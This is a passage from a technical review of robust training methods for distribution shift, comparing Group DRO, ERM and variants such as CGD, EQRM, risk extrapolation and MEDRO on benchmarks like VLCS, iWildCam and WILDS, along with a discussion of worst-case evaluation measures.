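Results on iWildCam are more mixed by other measures. Föll and colleagues report accuracy on new cameras of 71.5% for ERM and 72.7% for Group DRO, a difference well within the variation between runs. But macro F1, which counts every species equally, fell from 30.8% with ERM to 23.8% with Group DRO. Group DRO also did worse on new pictures from the training cameras, where accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6% and macro F1 from 47.1% to 37.5%, so the unfamiliar cameras can't explain the whole loss. Giving more weight to difficult cameras evidently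 did not help with rare species.

Amazon, a WILDS dataset of product reviews, treats each of 3,920 reviewers as a domain. Its official score is accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which is close to what Group DRO is supposed to improve. ERM scored 53.8% and Group DRO 53.3%.

Dividing the data very finely may contribute to Group DRO's failures. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) compared ways of grouping images of cells. With a step size of 1.0, Group DRO scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines and 42.3% when they were the plates that held the cells. The paper concludes that groups need to be meaningful as well as large enough. With hundreds of small groups, a few unusual images can determine which group has the highest loss.

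### Why four domains can't show a tail

Suppose a method fails badly on a tenth of all possible domains. A random sample of four test domains would include at least one of these failures only 34% of the time, and a sample of six would do so 47% of the time. It would take 29 domains to raise the chance to 95%. The DomainBed benchmarks have four or six domains each, and Eastwood and colleagues conclude that they don't allow a meaningful comparison of tail performance. Even iWildCam, with 48 cameras, has only about five beyond the 90th percentile.

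The lowest of four scores on VLCS is a poor measure for other reasons too. LabelMe was the worst held-out source in every comparison of ERM and Group DRO, so worst-domain accuracy on VLCS is accuracy on LabelMe. Well over half of the LabelMe images have doubtful labels, so a change in that score may reflect how well a model predicts the annotators' choices instead of how well it classifies difficult images. Leave-one-out testing also requires a new model for each held-out domain, so the lowest score is not the worst case of any single model.

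The domains in a benchmark aren't a random sample, and they may be too similar to represent hard cases. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how unfamiliar the domains of standard benchmarks are to a network, relative to one another, and found that domains from the same benchmark cluster together.

More domains would help only if each had enough examples. According to *Chaos Is a LADDER*, some iWildCam locations have only a handful of test images, so one error can determine the worst score. At a location with five images, one error lowers accuracy by 20 points. The paper instead averages accuracy over locations with at least 50 images, which is more stable but no longer measures the worst case. Eastwood and colleagues report an extreme example, a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains that average fewer than four molecules each. ERM's mean loss was 0.051 and its 99th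 percentile was 0.49, but its worst loss was 16.04.

A higher average can hide a lack of progress on the hardest domains. *DGSAM* (2025) describes a method that beat ERM on average but did only slightly better than ERM, or worse, on the two domains where ERM was weakest. The paper therefore reports the variance between domains alongside the average. Low variance is not enough by itself, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on every domain.

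### The "worst+gap" measure

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose a measure that combines the worst result with the difference between the worst and the best. For N held-out domains, it is

E_worst + (E_worst − E_best) / (N − 2)

where E_worst and E_best are the highest and lowest error rates. Lower values are better. The idea is that if errors already vary widely among the known domains, an unseen domain could be considerably worse than any of them.

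To derive the formula, suppose a model's error rates on all possible domains lie between a and b. Hwang and colleagues assume that the highest known error is at most (b − a)/N below b, and the lowest at most (b − a)/N above a. The gap between these two known errors is then at least (1 − 2/N)(b − a), so b − a is at most N/(N − 2) times the gap. The worst possible error, b, exceeds the highest known error, E_worst, by at most (b − a)/N, which is at most the gap divided by N − 2. Adding that amount to E_worst gives the measure.

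The assumption is strong for four domains. If a fixed model's error rates were evenly spread between a and b and the domains were independent draws, the limit would hold about 70% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also prove a theorem for evenly spread errors that estimates the worst possible error as (N + 1)/N times the known worst, or 1.25 times for four domains, with an uncertainty that grows with the range b − a. Both theorems concern a single model, so applying them to leave-one-out results also requires assuming that training on an extra domain does not raise the worst-case error.

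An example with coloured digits shows why the measure has two terms. Colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in three domains, and shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in all three.

| Model | Errors | Average | Worst | Gap | Worst+gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses colour | 10, 15, 20 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Uses shape | 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
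| Guesses | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The model that uses colour has the lowest average error and the lowest worst error, but it would fail if the link between colour and label reversed. The gap alone can't distinguish the model that uses shape from guessing, and only the combined measure selects the model that uses shape.

On the later VLCS runs with training-domain validation, the measure is 52.4 for ERM and 53.6 for Group DRO, so ERM is still ahead. But the measure depends only on the best and worst domains, so the drop of 3.9 points on SUN09, the largest difference between the two methods in those runs, has no effect on it. Improving accuracy on an easy domain can also make the score worse. If a method raised accuracy on Caltech101 by two points and changed nothing else, its VLCS score would worsen by one point.

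### How well the measures rank methods

To test worst+gap, Hwang and colleagues needed far more domains than the four in each of VLCS and PACS. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to each original domain, which gave 64 domains per benchmark including the clean ones. They chose a few as the known domains and ran leave-one-out tests on them, ranking 14 DomainBed methods by worst+gap and by average error. For the true ranking, they trained each method on all the known domains and found its worst error over the 64.

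The table gives the Spearman rank correlation with the true ranking, averaged over three runs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Benchmark | Known domains | Worst+gap | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted VLCS | 4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Corrupted VLCS | 8 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Corrupted PACS | 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted PACS | 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
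| Corrupted PACS, one style missing | 3 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Corrupted PACS, one style missing | 6 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Worst+gap had the higher correlation in all 18 runs, but the advantage was usually small, and correlations varied much more between runs than between the two measures. With four known VLCS domains, for example, the correlation for worst+gap ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. Both measures did worse when the known domains lacked one of the PACS styles, which is the case most like encountering a genuinely new domain.

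The true ranking also favours worst+gap, because Hwang and colleagues define the best method as the one with the lowest worst-case error, and worst+gap includes the worst known error. Someone who expects to meet many ordinary new domains might prefer the average. Adding the gap term doesn't always help. Across three artificial datasets, it raised the average correlation with the true ranking from 0.59 to 0.66, but on one of the three the worst error alone was the better measure.

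### Coloured digits and the choice of training domains

The advantage was much larger on coloured digits, where Hwang and colleagues created 101 domains in which colour matches the label from 0% to 100% of the time. The match rate was 80% to 90% in most of the known domains but 10% to 20% in a minority. Choosing by worst+gap found the truly best method in 25 of 36 runs, while choosing by the average found it in nine. Choosing by the average could give a worst-case error about 70 points higher than the best method's.

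Group DRO was the best method in 11 of the 12 scenarios after averaging over runs. Colour is misleading in some of the known domains, so a model that relies on colour has a high loss there and Group DRO gives those domains more weight. Most of the 101 test domains are equivalent to mixtures of the known ones. For instance, mixing equal parts of a domain with a 90% match and one with a 10% match gives a 50% match. The guarantee for mixtures therefore covers most of the test domains, but it would not cover a new photo collection in the same way.

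Salaudeen and Koyejo show how much results depend on which domains are available. They compared two sets of four domains and held out each domain in turn. Colour matched the label 90%, 80%, 70% and 10% of the time in the four domains of one set, and 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% in those of the other. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only shape could reach about 75% accuracy. The medians below are calculated from the four held-out accuracies in each set.

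| Colour matches in the four domains | Method | Median accuracy | Worst accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 10% | ERM | 73.1 | 16.3 |
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 10% | Group DRO | 70.9 | 36.4 |
| 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | ERM | 61.3 | 52.6 |
| 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | Group DRO | 71.6 | 69.7 |

When only one domain has a reversed colour cue, holding it out leaves three training domains in which colour predicts the label well. The median and worst accuracy then differ by 57 points for ERM and 35 for Group DRO. Group DRO appears to trade two points of median accuracy for 20 points in the worst domain, but its 36.4% there is still worse than guessing. With two reversed domains, at least one always remains in training, so the median and worst accuracy are close together, and Group DRO beats ERM on both.

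For this comparison, Salaudeen and Koyejo used labelled images from the test domain to choose the settings. In their three-domain experiment with ordinary validation, both methods scored only 10.0% on the reversed domain, as they had in DomainBed.

### Real exchanges and losses on both counts

A model that gives up average accuracy gains something in return if it does better on some plausible mix of test cases. On CivilComments, for example, if a website's comments combined the ordinary test mix with extra comments from the worst group, Group DRO would become more accurate than ERM once the extra comments made up about 14% of the total, assuming that both methods have the same worst group. Below that share, ERM makes fewer mistakes overall, and the choice depends on how much errors in the worst group matter. Waterbirds and CelebA involve the same kind of choice.

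On DomainNet, Group DRO was less accurate than ERM on every held-out domain, so it would be less accurate on any mix of them. On iWildCam, its higher mean and worst-camera losses and lower macro F1 suggest that it was also worse both on average and in the worst case, although it might still do better on some individual cameras.

In the runs above, Group DRO's average and worst-case scores were both lower on PovertyMap, PACS and VLCS, but by amounts that could be due to chance. These results don't show that Group DRO harms the worst case, but they also don't show a worst-case gain that could justify a lower average.

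## Trials of objectives between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed several changes to Group DRO, each aimed at a suspected weakness, so testing them also tests explanations for its failures. For example, if noise distorts the group weights, subtracting it from each group's loss should help. Of the methods below, only quantile risk minimisation and risk extrapolation seem to have results on VLCS.

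### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

Agarwal and Zhang propose to minimise the worst regret instead of the worst loss:

min over θ of max over g of { L_g(θ) − L_g* }

L_g* is the lowest expected loss that any allowed model reaches on group g. The only change to the algorithm is that each group weight grows with the regret, L_g − L_g*, instead of the loss L_g. In the earlier example of a domain with five classes and 10% wrong labels, no general rule can have a loss below 0.46. If the model has reached that limit and has a loss of 0.40 on a clean domain where a loss of zero is possible, group DRO favours the noisy domain. The regrets are 0 and 0.40, so the new objective favours the clean one.

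The difficulty is that nobody knows L_g*. Agarwal and Zhang's own algorithm solves a complete training problem at every iteration, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, give a cheaper procedure:

1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Measure each model's average loss on new examples from its own group, and use this as the estimate of L_g*.
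3. Run Group DRO with the estimates subtracted from the group losses.

Each stage uses T examples from each of the m groups, for a total of 3mT. For convex losses, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, which is close to the best possible rate. A second version trains the shared model and the separate models side by side, so a user can stop at any time. It updates each group's weight using the difference between the losses of the shared model and the group's separate model on the same example. On VLCS, either version would require training three extra networks, one for each training source.

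A group's own model can't have a lower expected loss than the best allowed model. Its loss therefore tends to overestimate L_g*, which makes the group's regret look too small. If the clean domain's separate model only reached a loss of 0.35, the estimated regret would be 0.05 instead of 0.40, and the domain would get too little weight. Small groups are most at risk, because their separate models have the least data.

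Large networks can cause the opposite error, because a network that memorises its group's wrong labels has a training loss close to zero. If training losses were used as the estimates, the method would subtract almost nothing from any group's loss and would effectively become Group DRO again. The estimates need to come from images that the separate networks haven't trained on.

In VLCS, a network trained only on LabelMe can learn that source's apparent bias towards "person" over "car". A shared network could match the first network's loss only by recognising which pictures come from LabelMe. If it can't, LabelMe's regret stays high, so it receives more weight. A specialised model distorts the regret criterion in a similar way in Agarwal and Zhang's counterexample.

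The kidney-transplant results of Mo and colleagues support the idea behind minimising regret, but only for linear models. No one seems to have tested regret-minimising training on VLCS.

### Favouring groups that help the others

Group DRO takes no account of what a step that helps one group does to the rest. Common Gradient Descent (CGD), the method that Piratla and colleagues compared with Group DRO on noisy labels, takes this into account through the groups' gradients. At each step, it multiplies the weight of group i by

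exp(η Σ_j √(L_i L_j) cos(g_i, g_j))

and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here g_i is the gradient of group i's loss, and the sum includes group i itself. The cosine is positive if a small step that lowers one group's loss also lowers the other's, and negative if it raises the other's. When the cosines between different groups are all zero, only L_i remains in the sum, and the update is the same as Group DRO's.

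Suppose three groups have losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The first two gradients point in the same direction, and each has a cosine of −0.5 with the third. Group DRO shifts weight towards the third group, which has the highest loss. CGD shifts weight towards the first two, because each scores 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, while the third scores 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Piratla and colleagues prove that a slightly simpler version of CGD approaches a stationary point of the average group loss, with every group counted equally. The proof gives no guarantee for the worst group, though CGD still did well on it in their experiments with known cues. Each cell gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

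| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 50.0 / 0.0 | 73.5 / 48.5 | 78.6 / 65.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.2 / 61.2 | 90.1 / 85.0 | 91.3 / 88.9 |
| CelebA | 95.2 / 45.2 | 92.9 / 86.1 | 92.5 / 90.0 |
| MultiNLI | 81.8 / 69.0 | 81.5 / 76.6 | 81.3 / 76.1 |

CGD improved on Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 3.9 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, about four and six times the standard error respectively, with little change in average accuracy. The gain on coloured digits was larger but less certain because results varied widely between runs. On Waterbirds, fixed weights based on group size reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, so about half of CGD's advantage over Group DRO there didn't require adapting the weights during training.

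On WILDS, CGD scored 69.1% on the worst group of CivilComments, close to Group DRO and 13 points above ERM. Its other scores were all close to ERM's:

- 69.4% average accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 70.3% for ERM
- 32.0% worst-region accuracy on FMoW, compared with 32.3%
- a worst correlation of 0.43 on the new countries of PovertyMap, compared with 0.45
- a worst correlation of 0.58 on its training countries, compared with 0.57

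CGD was slightly ahead of Group DRO on all four, but the differences could be due to chance. CGD did not beat ERM on new domains, which suggests that conflict between groups was not the main reason for Group DRO's results there.

### Setting the level of caution

Eastwood and colleagues object to the worst case because it may be very unlikely. They treat domains as random draws from a population, so every model has a distribution of losses across domains. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the model with the lowest α-quantile of that distribution:

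min over θ of the smallest t for which P(L_e(θ) ≤ t) ≥ α

L_e is the loss on a randomly drawn domain e. With α = 0.9, for example, the aim is to make t as low as possible while keeping the loss below t on at least 90% of domains. Setting α to 0.5 gives the median loss, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

Three training domains are too few to estimate a 90th percentile directly, so the practical algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to the training losses and takes the quantile from that. The simplest choice is a normal distribution, for which the objective is the mean loss plus z times the standard deviation, where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this to the earlier losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and gives the weight of each domain's gradient in the next step.

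| α | Objective | Weight, loss 0.2 | Weight, loss 0.5 | Weight, loss 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | −0.77 | 0.22 | 1.55 |

At α = 0.90, the objective is above 0.9, the value Group DRO would use, because the fitted distribution extends beyond the highest training loss. The easiest domain also has a negative weight, so training raises its loss, which brings the three losses closer together. High values of α are therefore more extreme than Group DRO, even though the method is meant to be less conservative.

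Eastwood and colleagues also describe a version closer to Group DRO, which minimises the average loss over the worst 1 − α fraction of domains. This is equivalent to capping each domain's weight at 1/(1 − α) times its usual value. With three equal domains, α = 1/3 caps each weight at one half, and the objective is the same as Group DRO's when α is at least 2/3.

The method suits data with many domains, such as iWildCam with its 243 training cameras. With α = 0.99, EQRM had a mean loss of 0.99 on the test cameras, compared with 1.31 for ERM and 1.73 for Group DRO. Its loss on the worst camera was 3.55, compared with 5.25 for ERM and 5.54 for Group DRO. But every EQRM run continued training from a fully trained ERM model. Even with α = 0.5, which doesn't target the tail, the mean loss was 1.11 and the worst loss 4.11, both lower than ERM's, so the extra training may account for part of the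 gain. On the dataset of molecules with tens of thousands of domains, EQRM with α = 0.99 had a worst loss of 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM, and an only slightly higher mean loss of 0.053, compared with 0.051.

### Reaching beyond mixtures

Risk extrapolation, from Krueger and colleagues, allows negative weights, so its combinations of domains may not be valid probability distributions. Suppose a feature appears in 90% of one domain's images and 60% of another's. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the extrapolated domain would have the feature in 105% of its images and lack it in −5%. The extrapolated loss may also be non-convex even when every training loss is convex, so the usual convergence proofs no longer apply.

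In practice, researchers normally use a smoother version, which *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives as

Σ L_g + λ Var(L_1, …, L_m)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on the variance of the training losses. If the variance is the mean squared deviation, domain i's gradient has weight 1 + 2λ(L_i − L̄)/m, where L̄ is the mean loss. With λ = 10, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give weights of about −1.2, 0.8 and 3.4. If the losses differ by only 0.01, the weights are nearly equal. In Group DRO, by contrast, a difference of 0.01 builds up over thousands of steps.

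Extrapolation worked much better than Group DRO on coloured digits. Eastwood and colleagues held out the domain with the reversed colour cue. After an initial phase of ERM, Group DRO reached 29.0% accuracy there, risk extrapolation 71.6% and EQRM 71.4%. A model trained on grey digits, which can't use colour, reached 72.1%. Eastwood and colleagues chose the settings using labelled images from the test domain, so the tuning was favourable. The results still support the explanation that Group DRO fails here because the test domain lies outside the mixtures of the training domains.

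Pushing the losses towards equality works less well when domains differ in noise. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes X₂. If the noise in Y varies between domains, a predictor that uses only X₁ has unequal losses, even though X₁ is the true cause. Only a predictor that uses X₂ alone has equal losses. The VLCS sources differ greatly in label noise, so equal losses are a doubtful goal there.

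### Quantiles and extrapolation on VLCS

Eastwood and colleagues report EQRM and risk extrapolation alongside ERM and Group DRO in DomainBed, using training-domain validation:

| Held-out source | ERM | Group DRO | EQRM | Risk extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| LabelMe | 64.3 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| SUN09 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| VOC2007 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
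| Average | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 78.3 |

EQRM's average of 77.8% ± 0.6 is practically the same as ERM's, and risk extrapolation's 0.8-point lead over ERM could also be due to chance. Neither method clearly improved accuracy on LabelMe, the worst source.

On SUN09, both methods avoid most or all of Group DRO's drop in accuracy, although they can also give extra weight to domains with high losses. If such weight always damaged the features, both methods should have lost accuracy too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the search may have selected settings that add little extra weight. EQRM's search drew α from 0.5 to 0.99, and values near 0.5 are close to ERM.

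EQRM also switched to its quantile objective late, by default after 2,500 steps of ERM, and then used a learning rate of 0.000001. Risk extrapolation commonly has a warm-up period as well, while Group DRO changes its weights from the first step. Starting Group DRO after the same ERM phase would show whether timing explains the difference on SUN09. The ERM phase hardly helped Group DRO on coloured digits, but the misleading cue was a separate obstacle there.

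On three other benchmarks, EQRM did better than ERM both on average and on the worst held-out domain. Each cell gives the average first and the worst domain second.

| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO | EQRM | Risk extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 85.5 / 79.3 | 84.4 / 78.3 | 86.5 / 80.8 | 84.9 / 77.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 / 52.4 | 66.0 / 52.7 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 66.4 / 53.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 / 35.7 | 43.2 / 36.4 | 47.8 / 38.8 | 46.4 / 38.7 |

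The gain of 3.6 points on clip art, the worst domain of OfficeHome, is about ten times its standard error. The worst-domain gains on PACS and TerraIncognita could be due to chance. On DomainNet, where risk extrapolation lost almost as much accuracy as Group DRO, EQRM averaged 41.0%, level with ERM. EQRM's late start and low learning rate may have limited the harm.

### A classifier for each domain

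Group DRO uses a single classifier, which has to compromise if different domains need different rules. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give each training domain its own final classifier on top of shared features. Their method, MEDRO, measures the loss R_ij of classifier i on domain j for every pairing, and minimises

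Σ_i R_ii + γ max over i, j of R_ij

The first term trains each classifier on its own domain, and the second lowers the highest loss among the m² pairings, of which there would be nine on VLCS. The domain of an image is unknown at test time, so MEDRO averages the outputs of all the classifiers or uses a small extra network to weight them.

The first term also gives weight to the average loss. If all the classifiers were identical, the objective would be the sum of the domain losses plus γ times the worst one. With three domains and γ = 1, the worst domain would have half the weight and the other two a quarter each. With iWildCam's 243 cameras, the worst would have less than 1%, so MEDRO should behave much more like ERM there than on VLCS.

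| Test | ERM | Group DRO | MEDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 95.9 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| CelebA, worst group | 39.2 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 95.5 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 23.5 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 31.5 |
| PovertyMap, average correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
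| PovertyMap, worst correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, MEDRO raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy somewhat. The worst-group gain of 3.7 points on CelebA is about three times its standard error, while the 2.2-point gain on Waterbirds could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 from a sweep on these two datasets, which may favour MEDRO slightly.

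Two further experiments suggest that the separate classifiers contribute. Across eight datasets from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the mean worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for Group DRO and 69.5% for MEDRO. Giving Group DRO several classifiers with different random starting points raised its accuracy only to 67.8%, so averaging several classifiers explains little of the gain. On Waterbirds, a penalty that forced MEDRO's classifiers to be alike lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 83.9%, about the same as Group DRO's. MEDRO's practical advantage is modest, though, since simply reweighting the groups gave 68.7% across the eight datasets.

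The WILDS comparisons are less fair. On Camelyon17, MEDRO started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the baselines in the table started from scratch. ERM with pretraining reached 84.2%, so pretraining alone could account for most of MEDRO's lead. MEDRO's remaining lead of 3.6 points is about four times the standard error, but there is no pretrained Group DRO result for comparison.

MEDRO beat ERM by only 0.5 points on iWildCam, even with extra image augmentation. For PovertyMap, its listed settings include ImageNet pretraining. Piratla and colleagues, who report the same worst-case scores for ERM and Group DRO, used a PovertyMap network without pretraining. MEDRO's improvements on PovertyMap may therefore come partly from pretraining, and its lead over ERM there is within the usual variation.

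### Allowing for changes within each group

Group DRO assumes that the examples within each group keep their relative frequencies. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* relaxes this by replacing each group's loss with the worst loss over a set of nearby distributions:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g max over P in B_g of E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

B_g contains every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the group's data. This distance measures how far one set of examples must be moved to match another. Distributions in B_g can therefore include slightly altered examples, which reweighting the original data could not produce.

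At each training step, the algorithm first shifts every example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty γ on how far it moves. It then updates the group weights using the losses on the shifted examples, and finally updates the model. In the paper's experiments, the shift alone took 100 small steps per example, which would take a lot of computation with a large image network.

The paper tested the method on the income data mentioned earlier, with a different mix of education levels in training and testing.

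| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 54.7 | 8.2 |
| DRO without groups | 51.7 | 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Group DRO with uncertainty within groups | 71.5 | 61.3 |

Both gains over Group DRO are about twice their standard errors. When the paper varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, the new method kept its worst-group accuracy at 60% to 63%, while Group DRO's was about 40% to 45%. These results use the best γ from a sweep between 0.0001 and 8. Performance hardly changed across the sweep, so it is unclear how much the permitted movement of the examples contributed.

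It's also unclear whether this would help with photographs. Small changes to the pixels of a cluttered street scene don't turn it into a close-up of a single object, which is the kind of change that matters when Caltech101 is the held-out domain. The method doesn't distinguish clean labels from wrong ones either, so it could further raise the loss of a badly labelled source and give that source even more weight.

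### Which changes help, and where

The table compares several of these results with Group DRO in the same paper. Differences are in percentage points.

| Method and data | Change in average | Change in worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CGD, Waterbirds | +1.2 | +3.9 |
| CGD, CelebA | −0.4 | +3.9 |
| MEDRO, Waterbirds | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| MEDRO, CelebA | −1.5 | +3.7 |
| Uncertainty within groups, income | +2.0 | +5.2 |
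| EQRM, OfficeHome | +1.5 | +3.3 |
| EQRM, VLCS | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Risk extrapolation, VLCS | +1.6 | +1.0 |

CGD has a better record than MEDRO on data with a known cue, because it raised worst-group accuracy about as much without a clear loss in average accuracy. The comparison is indirect, since the two papers used different baseline runs. Both methods still had lower average accuracy than ERM on CelebA.

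For new domains, ERM is the harder baseline to beat. EQRM on OfficeHome is the clearest case in DomainBed of a method improving on ERM in the worst domain without lowering the average. On VLCS, no method has shown a convincing gain over ERM.

Of these methods, only risk extrapolation has VLCS results from the same set of runs as ERM and Group DRO. Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM with the same number of random settings and repetitions, but took the baseline scores from DomainBed's published tables. Neither CGD nor MEDRO has a VLCS result. A fair comparison would give every method the same pretrained network, augmentation, ERM phase and search budget, and report accuracy on each source under all the selection rules. It should also include ERM trained for equally long, since some of the gains above may come from extra training alone.
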